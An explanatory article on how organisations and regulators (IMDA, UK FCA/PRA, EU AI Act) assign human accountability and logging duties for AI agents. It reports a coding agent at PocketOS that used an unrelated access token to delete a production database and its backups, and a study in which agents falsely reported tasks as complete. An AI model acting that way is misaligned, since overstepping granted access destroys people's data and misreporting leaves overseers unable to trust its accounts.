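# Accountability and logging for AI agents: what a responsible person needs in order to oversee them

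## What does it mean for a person to answer for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools such as email, databases or payments. Companies use agents to write software, process documents and deal with customers. Because agents work with little step-by-step supervision, many rules and company policies require a named human to answer for what they do. That person was usually not watching when the agent acted, so to account for its actions afterwards they depend on a log, a time-ordered record of events that software makes automatically as the agent runs.

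### How one task becomes a series of actions

A language model on its own turns text into more text. *Building effective agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes two ways of making such a model do things. In a workflow, programmers fix the order of the steps in advance. In an agent, the model's output determines which step comes next and which tool runs. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) similarly distinguishes agents from fixed scripts and single model calls, because an agent's behaviour changes as new observations come in.

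Ordinary software, usually called the harness, connects the model to the world. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop of planning, acting and observing. The model plans, and the harness turns its output into actions and returns the results as new input. The harness can also hold an action until a human approves it.

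*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the loop, slightly simplified here. An employee asks an agent to reply to a customer. The harness sends the model this request, the company's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns structured text that names the customer database and specifies a query. The harness runs the query and adds the result to the model's next input. A second model call produces the text of an email and a request to send it, and the harness passes both to the mail server. A third model call produces a short message telling the employee that the task is finished. The employee's one-sentence request led to three model calls and two tool calls, but the employee may have seen only the final message. The log entries for this task, linked from the request to the final action, form its trace.

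The damage such a sequence can do depends heavily on the agent's access. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) defines an agent as a model within a control loop, an interface, a representation of the current state and a set of permissions. It also notes that a weak model can hold broad credentials. The agent in the example could read customer records and send email under an employee's name because people had connected it to both systems.

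The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed private data. Someone at the company now has to find out what happened, whether it broke company policy, and who or what was responsible. According to Nian and colleagues, most organisations that run agents today could not answer those questions with confidence.

### Accountability as a relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007), a scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct to the forum, which may ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Later writers on AI have borrowed this definition, which is narrower than the loose use of "accountable" to mean, often, open, honest or well run. For an AI agent, the accountable person is the named human who must explain the agent's conduct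 to someone entitled to ask, and who bears the consequences.

Some scholars hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability. Bovens sides with those who also require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. The sanction can be formal, such as a fine or disciplinary measure, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose it itself, since many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress.

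Under this definition, a company that published its complete agent logs on a website would be transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular body would be examining them. Accountability also differs from control, which a manager exercises in advance by writing an agent's instructions. An account comes after the fact, though people who expect to be questioned tend to adjust what they do beforehand.

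Bovens was writing about European public institutions, but most of the definition also applies to a private firm and its software, with some adaptation. The actor can be an individual or an organisation, and may face several forums with different standards. After the email, a court would ask whether the disclosure was lawful, while the company's auditors might care more about whether staff followed procedure. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) applies the scheme directly to agents and adds the person affected by the action, who may need only a few facts: which action involved them, on what claimed authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction.

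Shi and DiFranzo argue that a log can be evidence within such a procedure but cannot replace it. They examined 63 public research papers, technical documents and similar sources on agents to see which parts of the procedure a reader could identify. Records of the agent's actions were clearly visible in 37 sources. A checkpoint before a consequential action was clear in 6, a way to undo or repair the effects in 2, and a route for someone to challenge the action in 1. One person did most of the coding. The counts also cover only what developers and researchers choose to describe, and the companies behind these systems may have controls that they do not publish. Still, records appeared far more often than the other parts, as one would expect in a field that keeps them mainly for debugging.

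Nian and colleagues define accountability more narrowly. For them, it is achieved when an auditor can determine from the record whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for any violation. Their definition includes no forum with power over anyone, and the responsible party may be a software component. This is a sensible target for an engineer designing a log, but it leaves open who would have to explain the email to the customer whose data it contained.

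### Cause, liability and oversight

A person can be accountable for a harm without having done anything to cause it. Reid and colleagues use the term attribution for tracing an outcome to the agents and people whose actions produced it. In the email case, attribution might lead to a database query that returned more fields than the task required, or to an instruction that someone wrote months earlier. Where several agents interact, attribution may not identify a single source, because some failures arise from the combination and no one part was at fault. The accountable person must still explain the outcome, so a regulator may call the head of customer service even if they did nothing to cause the harm.

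Legal liability is a separate matter. It determines who must pay compensation or face a penalty under a particular body of law, and it can vary by country and legal field. The accountable person may owe the board an explanation without owing anyone damages, and a company whose product contributed to a harm may not be liable for it. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, cites a 2024 dissent by Andrew Ferguson, now chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, in a case about an AI writing tool that could produce fake consumer reviews. Ferguson argued that a provider is liable only if it knows or has reason to know that customers will use its technology to deceive, not merely because they could.

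Oversight happens while the agent is working. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the supervision of a system by at least one human, typically with authority to influence the system's behavior or effects. The overseer is the person who watches or approves an agent's work day to day. In a small firm, the overseer may also be the accountable person. In a larger one, the employee who checks outgoing drafts is the overseer, and a manager who has never seen a draft answers for the whole arrangement.

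### Why rules name a human

A person must answer for an AI agent partly because accountability, by definition, requires an actor who can face consequences, and an agent is poorly suited to that role. Reid and colleagues observe that agents' identities are transient and that deterrents such as dismissal and liability do not apply to them. An operator can shut down an agent after a mistake and start an identical copy with the same flaw a moment later.

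An agent can produce text in the form of an explanation, so people can easily mistake it for a party to the conversation. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a problem with its credentials. According to Brinsa, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's production database and the backups. The whole incident took about nine seconds. Afterwards the agent generated a written confession that listed the rules it had violated. The confession did not compensate the company, and it did not explain why people had chosen to leave a token that could delete production data where the agent could use it, or to let the cloud platform delete the data without a second confirmation. An agent's report of its own work is also unreliable as evidence. In the laboratory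 study *Agents of Chaos* (2026), some agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise.

Ferguson has made a similar point from the enforcement side. According to Brinsa, the chairman promised at a Reuters event in September 2026 to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and said that when AI companies had blamed a system for escaping control, audit trails later showed it had followed instructions. The PocketOS agent doesn't fit that description well because it broke its written rules, though it stayed within the access that people had given it. Ferguson's remarks express an attitude and have no legal force.

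A company can answer for an AI agent, for example by paying a fine, and Reid and colleagues ask only for an identifiable "responsible party" for each one. The case for naming a person, rather than just the company, rests largely on the problem of many hands, which Bovens discusses, following earlier work in political ethics. When many people contribute to an outcome, outsiders struggle to tell who did what, and each contributor can blame another.

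Agents increase the number of people and organisations whose decisions contribute to an outcome. In Brinsa's version of the email case, the user wanted only a draft. The deployer, the organisation that put the agent to work, had connected it to customer records and outgoing mail. The developer, the company that built the application, had configured it to send without confirmation. Each can truthfully say that the disclosure would not have happened without someone else's decision.

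Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with this:

- It can hold the organisation to account as a single body, which avoids the need to identify individuals at all.
- It can start with the person at the top, who takes the blame in public and then questions subordinates in private.
- It can pick any member and make them answer for the whole, which Bovens considers hard to justify except in small collegiate bodies such as cabinets.
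- It can judge each individual by their own contribution.

Bovens regards the individual approach as the fairest and the others as cruder but easier to apply. To judge individual contributions, the forum needs records that establish what each person did. If the company cannot show who granted the agent permission to send email, the forum has little choice but to blame the organisation as a whole or whoever sits at the top. Naming a person in advance settles who must appear, but does not by itself make blaming them fair. If a manager holds the title without any influence over the agent, punishing them is convenient but unfair.

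### What the named person needs

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

Causal power means being able to make a real difference to the system or its effects. In the email case, an overseer with causal power can hold a message before it leaves or withdraw the agent's permission to send. A broken stop button, or an objection that colleagues routinely ignore, does not count. Epistemic access means having sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the agent is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to.

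Self-control means being able to choose a course of action and carry it through, which requires attention as well as freedom. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. An employee approving the three-hundredth draft of the day is in much the same position. The last condition, fitting intentions, means wanting to reduce the risk with due regard for other interests. An overseer whose bonus depends on how many complaints the team closes per hour has a reason to let doubtful emails through.

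On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A company can make a person answerable to a regulator by naming them in a policy, but it cannot make them morally responsible that way for a risk they had no power to prevent or no way of knowing about.

A log directly helps only with epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list log files among the features that make a system understandable, along with explanations of its outputs and what-if analyses, and they say these features contribute only to epistemic access. Causal power comes from other features, such as stop buttons, manual control and the ability to undo a decision. Self-control and good intentions depend on training, rest and sensible job design. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a perfect log would have recorded every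 step but would not have given anyone time to interrupt it.

Accountability may also improve oversight indirectly, because people who know they will have to explain themselves might pay closer attention and try harder. Sterz and colleagues think so, but they also think it could backfire, because an overseer who must file a report after every override, and who doubts that the explanation will satisfy anybody, may stop overriding. They offer this as a hypothesis and present no measurements. A log that records human interventions in more detail than human inaction could plausibly have the same result.

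The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, and they are deliberately vague about how much power or knowledge is enough because that varies with the stakes. They were not written with AI agents particularly in mind, and the original examples include factory robots and software that ranks university applicants. Later work has found the conditions usable. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about designing oversight tools, adopts all four and tries to support them through better interfaces. It concedes that designers may be unable to stop a person with conflicting interests or bad intentions from overseeing badly.

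The conditions for accountability are harder to meet for agents than for software that only makes recommendations, because agents act quickly. An admissions officer has time to disregard a ranking, but a manager can't unsend an agent's email that discloses information. The manager's chance to prevent the disclosure came earlier, in deciding which records the agent could read and whether a human had to approve each message. If someone else made those decisions, the trace will let the manager describe the disclosure accurately, but the manager had no way to prevent it.

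## Who should be named, and what must that person be able to show?

An organisation has to settle who decides what before it names a responsible person, because a manager cannot answer well for decisions that belonged to someone else. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives detailed, non-binding advice on this to organisations that build agents for their own use or buy them from others. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, publishes the framework and revised it in May 2026 after comments from more than 60 companies.

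### Dividing the work inside a company

IMDA sorts an organisation's staff into four groups. Leaders, such as board members and department heads, set agents' goals, permitted uses and limits on data access, and decide how problems reach senior people. Product teams turn those goals into a working agent, test it and monitor it after launch. Security teams set minimum protections and stage attacks on the agent to find its weaknesses. Users follow the usage policy, attend training and report faults.

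In the case of the email that disclosed a customer's private data, this division means investigators would first ask the leader who set the agent's access limits why it could read so much of the customer database. If the leader had set a narrow limit and the product team had connected the whole database anyway, they would then ask the product team. The agent's log would show the same query in both cases, so to tell them apart, investigators would also need a record of what the leader decided.

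The framework includes an example from PwC Singapore, a professional services firm that uses three agents, mostly in sequence, to draft sections of internal reports. The "use case owner" confirms that the purpose is legitimate, and remains accountable for responsible use and human oversight. A technology risk team advises on access rights and controls. The firm's development unit, AI Factory, writes the prompts, selects the model, configures the tools and manages updates. The staff who use the drafts check and approve them before anyone relies on them.

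PwC comes close to naming one person, because the owner is a single role. But the owner does not choose the model or write the instructions. To fairly be held accountable for the application, the owner would need notice from AI Factory before either one changed, and the authority to refuse the change. PwC's description does not mention that authority. The stakes are fairly low, since a human reads each draft before use. The owner's power to stop an agent would matter far more if the agent paid invoices.

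IMDA also recommends that each agent have its own verifiable identity, listed in a central register and tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. The organisation should record whether the agent was acting independently or on behalf of a particular user. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. This helps with tracing an action, but only a link to a human user leads directly to a person. If a sub-agent's identity is tied to a supervising agent, someone has to follow the links upward until they reach a human. If an agent's identity is tied to a department, the register needs to name the department's head and be updated when that person leaves.

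IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems are usually designed for one individual logging in, and that they work poorly when an agent acts for several people with different permissions or creates sub-agents.

### When the agent comes from a supplier

Many deployers buy their agents, so another company has much of the relevant knowledge. IMDA still holds the deployer accountable. It advises deployers to settle each side's obligations in the contract and to ask suppliers how the agent handles data. It also advises them to ask for technical features such as a separate identity token for each agent and logs of tool calls and data access. If the supplier can't provide these, IMDA advises the deployer to consider another product, build its own, or narrow the task, for example by keeping the agent away from sensitive data.

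The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's examples, chose the last of these routes. By default, it confines the agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's own system, so they can't act freely across MSD's data. MSD still may not know exactly how such an agent works, but the agent can do less, so there is less that anyone would have to explain.

UK financial firms have found it hard to assess whether their suppliers' use of AI fits the firms' own risk rules. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how these firms treat customers and markets, described this as a "challenge". The article covers the FCA's discussions with around 140 firms during 2025.

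### How the UK makes a senior manager answer

Singapore's guidance lets each organisation choose who is accountable, whereas UK law assigns duties to named individuals in finance. It does this through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms. The FCA enforces the regime together with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

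A firm that wants to appoint someone to a senior management function, such as chief executive or head of operations, normally applies to the regulator, which decides whether the candidate is fit for the role. The FCA has proposed letting firms notify it of some appointments instead of applying, and lawyers warn in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* that this could let unsuitable people through.

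The firm also submits a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business the person manages. If something fails later, the regulator can start from this document instead of reconstructing the firm's hierarchy from job titles and emails.

An error by an AI agent does not by itself make the manager liable. Under what the FCA and PRA call the duty of responsibility, the regulator has to prove that:

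1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
2. the manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which the breach occurred;
3. the manager did not take the steps that a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach from occurring or continuing.

On the third point, a law Parliament passed in 2013 would have required senior bank managers to prove their own diligence. Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016, and the regulator now has to prove that the manager fell short.

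A second route is through the regulators' conduct rules, which do not depend on proving a breach by the firm. These rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their area is under effective control and complies with regulation. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, in an article on how the regime applies to AI, that the FCA looks for "personal culpability" under its guidance on these rules, meaning that the conduct was deliberate or fell below a reasonable standard in the circumstances.

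The regulator bears the burden of proof, but this protects managers less than it may seem to. An investigator can obtain the firm's emails, test reports and complaints data, and a manager who received a warning will want to show what they did about it. Under its enforcement guidance, the FCA also considers what a competent manager would have done at that time, in that role, without hindsight. To rely on that standard, the manager needs dated records of what they knew when they approved the agent and at each later point when they let it continue.

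It is less obvious which manager should answer for AI. The FCA and PRA have told Parliament that they see no need for a dedicated senior manager for it. In many firms, attention will therefore fall on the head of operations, who usually runs technology, and on the chief risk officer. Addleshaw Goddard argues that it will fall on other managers too. If an agent handles insurance claims, for example, the manager responsible for claims also has a duty to take reasonable steps, and probably can't escape it by pointing to the head of technology.

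That seems right for agents in general. The head of claims knows what a good decision looks like, hears about complaints and can send the work back to humans. The head of technology may understand the software better but may have no authority over how the firm treats a claimant. A company outside finance could likewise name the head of the business area that uses the agent, and write down which decisions belong to technology, security and risk staff.

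### What Carlos Abarca failed to check

The closest precedent concerns a bank's computer systems, not AI. In April 2018 TSB, a British retail bank, moved its customers to a new IT platform. The data arrived intact, but the platform immediately began to fail, disrupting branch, telephone, online and mobile banking. TSB did not return to normal until December 2018. In December 2022 two UK regulators, the FCA and the PRA, fined the bank £48.65 million. In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 after a 30% discount for settling.

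Abarca's failure concerned a supplier, SABIS, an IT company belonging to TSB's Spanish parent group. SABIS was responsible for building and running the platform and relied on many subcontractors. According to the PRA's final notice, Abarca did not ensure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS's ability and capacity as the project went on, or obtain enough assurance that SABIS was ready to operate the platform. SABIS had confirmed its readiness in writing before the launch, but its statements about its subcontractors were partly expectations and good intentions rather than facts about completed work. The PRA held that Abarca should have challenged this.

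A manager who buys an AI agent will receive similar assurances. The supplier may say that it has tested the agent thoroughly and that the company providing the underlying model has strong safeguards. After Abarca, a prudent manager would ask which version the supplier tested, on what tasks and with what results. They would also ask whether the supplier had checked the model company's safeguards or was repeating what that company had told it, and they would keep a record of the answers.

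The precedent has limits. Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. The PRA also relied on a conduct rule rather than the duty of responsibility. Finally, a bank migration has a launch date, so everyone knows when a decision is due, but an agent's behaviour can change whenever a supplier updates the model, perhaps without anyone asking the manager to decide anything.

### A reasonable decision that still harms people

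Addleshaw Goddard describes a harder hypothetical, in which a senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in tests and sped up decisions in a pilot. Advisers warn that it may behave unexpectedly in some cases because of technical limits that nobody can yet overcome. The manager's firm adds imperfect safeguards. Once the tool is running, the average time to reach a decision falls from a month to two days, and 95% of customers get the same result as before, only faster. For the other 5%, the tool fails badly and causes serious harm.

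The lawyers see strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but they consider the matter arguable under the current regime. Much depends on details the hypothetical leaves open, such as what the manager had been told about the tool. A manager who approved it for everyone after receiving a test report showing that it mishandles claims from people with unusual medical histories would be in a much weaker position than one who had received only a general warning that the technology can be unpredictable.

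The duty covers breaches that continue as well as breaches that occur, so it also matters how quickly a manager learns of a failure. If the tool decides 1,000 cases a day and 5% of those decisions harm someone, it harms 50 people a day. If the manager sees figures only once a month, about 1,500 people could be harmed before anyone senior notices. Monthly reporting would be unreasonable in that case, even though the decision to approve the tool may have been reasonable. When an agent acts quickly and at scale, a manager may be more likely to be held responsible for how they monitored it than for the decision to launch it.

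Addleshaw Goddard draws a similar lesson from past enforcement over IT projects. In its view, the regime already requires senior managers to consider a tool's purpose, understand what it depends on, examine how staff tested and approved it, and evaluate how it performs. Those cases can't settle how to judge whether a person acted reasonably when the software itself made the decision.

### What the regulators have said about agents

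The House of Commons Treasury Committee noticed this uncertainty and in January 2026 asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers need when AI might cause harm. According to the software vendor Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), the committee's report quotes David Geale of the FCA as saying that individuals are "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI. This makes clear who must answer to the regulator, but not what that person should have done before the harm occurred.

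In July, Sheldon Mills published a wider review that the FCA had commissioned, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026). It drew on 140 written submissions and concluded that the senior managers regime still applies. No firm argued for changing the regime's model of accountability, although many were working out how to keep complying as they automated more. They wanted clarity about the existing rules, perhaps because they preferred a familiar standard to an unknown replacement.

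Mills describes five roles that a human can have in relation to AI. An operator uses it as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts with it. In the consultant role, the human receives the AI's recommendations but makes the decision. An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared, and an observer monitors results while the AI acts continuously within agreed limits. Mills finds that existing regulation works well for the first three roles, but less well when the human only approves or observes. Accountability is then harder to trace, particularly when models change over time and firms depend on outside providers.

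AI agents mostly belong at that end, so the finding that the regime remains sound is less reassuring for them than it first appears. Mills recommends "adaptive guidance" on how senior managers stay accountable as firms delegate more to AI. Discussing the infrastructure that agents would need in finance, he also envisages that others could trace what an agent was authorised to do, what it did and what resulted. Payment companies are already developing records that identify the agent, the customer's consent and the transaction. These are proposals and commercial projects, and Mills leaves it to the FCA's board and executives to decide what to adopt.

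The FCA had already ruled out new regulations for AI, and in October it published examples of good and poor practice instead. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws these examples from its supervision, its contacts with industry and its testing programmes. They cover the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to a Latham & Watkins briefing in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The lawyers advise firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and have evidence ready of how they meet the FCA's expectations. O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026) reports that the FCA also warned about "overreliance" on AI providers, a problem close to the failing for which the PRA had fined Abarca.

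David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the October findings shed little light on what the regulator expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, Investment Week, 2026).

Six days after Rundle's article, the FCA added a page about agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress.

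The page also covers customers' own agents. If a customer's agent instructs a bank to make a payment, the bank needs to be able to establish that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer consented to and what the agent may do. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that the FCA's consumer guidance describes several ways to grant such authority, such as approving each transaction or setting limits in advance and letting the agent act within them. If the customer set limits in advance, the bank would need to be able to find the limits in force when the payment went out, because the customer would not have approved that particular payment.

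This answers part of Rundle's complaint. A senior manager now has a short list of subjects to master, and the reference to real-time controls suggests that an annual review will not be enough for a fast-moving agent. But Albu's account doesn't cover how much testing is adequate, how often a manager should look at results or how long to keep the evidence. Some vagueness is defensible, since an agent that summarises meetings doesn't need the same controls as one that lends money, and detailed rules would soon be out of date. But it means managers may not learn what was reasonable until the regulator disagrees with them.

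### Does the named person become a scapegoat?

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, coined the term "moral crumple zone" and developed it in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

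One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious errors, but years of reliable automation had also given them little practice at this. Accounts that blame only the pilots leave out the people who designed this division of work.

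The usual reply is that a person's liability should depend on the information and authority they had. The UK test partly does this, because it is based on what someone in the manager's position could reasonably have done. It also applies to people higher up the organisation than those in most of Elish's cases. A bank's head of operations can delay a launch or change a supplier, while a pilot in a falling aircraft has no such options.

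This reply is weaker on information. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Treasury Committee heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of complex and opaque AI tools, and the firm doubts that detailed checks on a proprietary system are always realistic. But if ignorance were a complete excuse, managers would have a reason to learn as little as possible. Regulators therefore also consider what a manager should have known. This could again make the manager a scapegoat, because after a disaster it is easy to name a question that someone should have asked.

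A manager who cannot see inside a product may still have the authority to refuse to connect it to payments, or to let it draft but not send, and it is fair to hold them to that choice. It is not fair if the board ordered the deployment over their objection, or if another department controlled the agent's access. In either case, the firm has named the wrong person. The manager's best protection is a written record of the objection and of who overruled it.

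Employees below senior management are more exposed to blame. In PwC's arrangement, the staff who use the drafts have to check them for accuracy. If a false figure gets through, the approval record identifies a particular employee, while any decision to have them check forty drafts an hour may be recorded only in a planning spreadsheet. An agent's log could make this worse by recording the exact time of the reviewer's click but not their workload, their training or the decision to remove a second check. Senior managers have the reasonable-steps test, but an employee facing an internal disciplinary hearing may have no comparable protection.

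A company can reduce this risk by naming someone with authority over both the agent and the reviewers' working conditions. Its investigators should also collect records of the decisions that shaped the review, such as those on staffing and time targets, before they judge the reviewer. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

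### Should the firm alone answer?

If blaming individuals is so difficult, it would be simpler to hold only the firm responsible. The firm chose the agent, profits from it and has the money to compensate customers. It can't claim that another department made the decision. When several individually defensible choices cause a failure, blaming one person may distort what happened. Addleshaw Goddard also reports that the Treasury Committee seems to have received evidence that worry about personal liability may be discouraging some firms from adopting AI.

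TSB's fine was nearly 600 times Abarca's, and the bank also paid customers more than £32 million in redress, which no senior manager could have covered. A personal penalty therefore has to serve a different purpose, mainly to give a particular person a reason to ask awkward questions before the launch. A corporate fine falls on shareholders, often years later, when the people who made the decision may have left.

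The UK approach therefore combines two rules. The firm owes the customer a remedy whether or not any manager was at fault, and the manager answers separately for their own conduct. This seems better than either rule alone, because customers can be compensated without waiting for someone to prove personal blame, and a manager who acted sensibly isn't liable just because the firm must pay. It is harder to tell whether this makes firms safer, because enforcement cases begin with failures and so provide little evidence about the launches that a cautious manager stopped.

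### The evidence a named person needs

A senior manager can't produce most of the relevant evidence after the event. Addleshaw Goddard suggests starting with a map of where the business area uses AI, since nobody can oversee an agent they don't know about. For each agent that could cause serious harm, the manager then needs a record of the approval, the test results and warnings they saw before giving it, and the limits they set. They also need the performance figures they received afterwards and a record of what they did in response. The facts behind those figures are in the agent's log, but evidence of the human decisions has to come from minutes, contracts and emails.

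Some of this can go into the agent's permissions. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company that appears in IMDA's framework, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the rates for mandatory contributions, the caps on expense claims and the maximum bank transfer. The system checks every action against the credential, blocks anything outside it and logs both permitted and blocked actions.

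If the agent overpaid someone, an investigator could check whether the payment was within the director's limits. If it was, the investigator could ask the director why the ceiling was so high, while a payment above the limits would point to a fault in the control. Terminal 3 sells this kind of technology and is describing its own system, so the example shows a design, not tested performance. The credential records only what the director authorised, so the director would still need the calculation behind the ceiling to show that it was sensible.

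Regulators may soon want such evidence faster. Mills recommends that the FCA use AI to monitor firms almost continuously, with human supervisors still making the decisions. Mills notes that this depends on firms providing timely, structured data. A manager who now has weeks to prepare an explanation after a complaint could then have to explain a pattern that the regulator noticed first.

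## What records does the law require, and what limits them?

The UK's rules for senior managers in finance leave each manager to work out which records would prove that they took reasonable steps. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more specific and requires some AI systems to produce logs automatically. The Act has no separate category for AI agents. Its logging duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, mostly because of the work they do. Annex III lists this work, which includes selecting job applicants, assessing credit and identifying people by their faces. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices or machinery can also be high-risk. The Act calls the developer of a high-risk system its "provider".

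### What a high-risk system must record

According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The log has to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a "substantial modification";
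- helping the developer monitor the system after sale;
- helping the deployer monitor it in use.

The article leaves developers to decide which events those are. aai-institute's engineering guide *Record-Keeping* suggests logging each use of the model and its circumstances, so that engineers can find the inputs behind unwanted behaviour and notice when performance drifts. An agent's log would also need to record its actions. In the case of the email that disclosed private data, the harm came from a database query and a sent message, and a log of the model's outputs alone would not establish that either took place.

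Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, for example when police compare faces from a street camera with a watchlist. That log must include at least:

- the start and end of each use;
- the database against which the system checked the images;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The list is fairly limited. The log must include the image of a person who matched, but need not include the faces of everyone else who walked past. It must also name the people who verified the match, because Article 14 generally forbids a deployer to act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

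No such list exists for recruitment or credit. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary system logs, which record inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions, are insufficient under Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. It argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, and that such logs miss these. This is a good reason to record more, but it is less certain that the law requires it, because lawmakers expressly required the reviewers' identities for biometric systems and could have done the same elsewhere. But a deployer can hardly monitor a system that depends on human review without knowing whether the review happened.

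### When a change is a substantial modification

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change to a system after it goes on the market or into service. A change counts only if the developer did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, which is the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the developer had it assessed.

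Suppose the developer of a recruitment agent replaces its underlying model. The change is probably not a substantial modification if the original assessment covered it and set the tests that a new model had to pass. If nobody planned for the change, its status depends on whether the agent still complies, for example whether it remains as accurate as the developer declared. A change of purpose is easier to recognise. If the developer had assessed the agent only for filtering out applicants without a required licence, ranking the remaining applicants by personality would be a new purpose.

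A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. If the system remains high-risk, a deployer that makes the modification also takes on the developer's legal duties under Article 25. A deployer that edits an agent's instructions or connects a new tool could become responsible for much more than it expected. The log can help by recording the agent's model version, instructions, tools and permissions at the time of each action. To find out whether the developer had planned for a change, investigators would also need the assessment file.

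### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and stop it in a safe state.

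Stopping an agent safely is harder than stopping software that only produces a score. If an overseer halts a recruitment agent after it has sent 40 of 100 rejection emails, 60 applicants are still waiting and the first 40 may have received wrong decisions. To make the situation safe, someone has to know which emails went out and be able to correct them. The developer would need to plan for this, and the overseer would need the trace.

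The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Together with Article 14, this covers much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access, but it does less to address an overseer's motives. The article does not define "support", which could reasonably include enough time to read what the agent produces.

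Many deployers will struggle to prove that they meet this duty. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. Better evidence would show who the named reviewer is, what decisions that person may make, when they should intervene and how they escalate problems. The company would also need a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An agent's log would contain little of this unless someone designed the approval process to record its decisions there.

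### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 12 requires only that systems be able to record logs. Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documents those rules already require.

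Limiting the duty to logs "under their control" is a problem for agents because one task can leave records at several companies. If an employer rents a recruitment agent, the developer may hold the record of model calls while the employer's systems hold the emails and calendar entries. Each company could meet its duty while neither could reconstruct the whole task. The employer can prevent this by securing access to the developer's logs in the contract, and should test that access before a dispute. According to the IAPP article, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that a policy covers the particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

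The six-month minimum may also be too short. In France, a person can sue over discrimination at work for five years after it comes to light. An employer that deletes everything after six months might meet the minimum but be unable to defend its decision to reject an applicant, or to discover that the applicant's complaint was justified. The period "appropriate to the intended purpose" for a recruitment agent is therefore probably longer, at least for the records that explain why the agent rejected someone.

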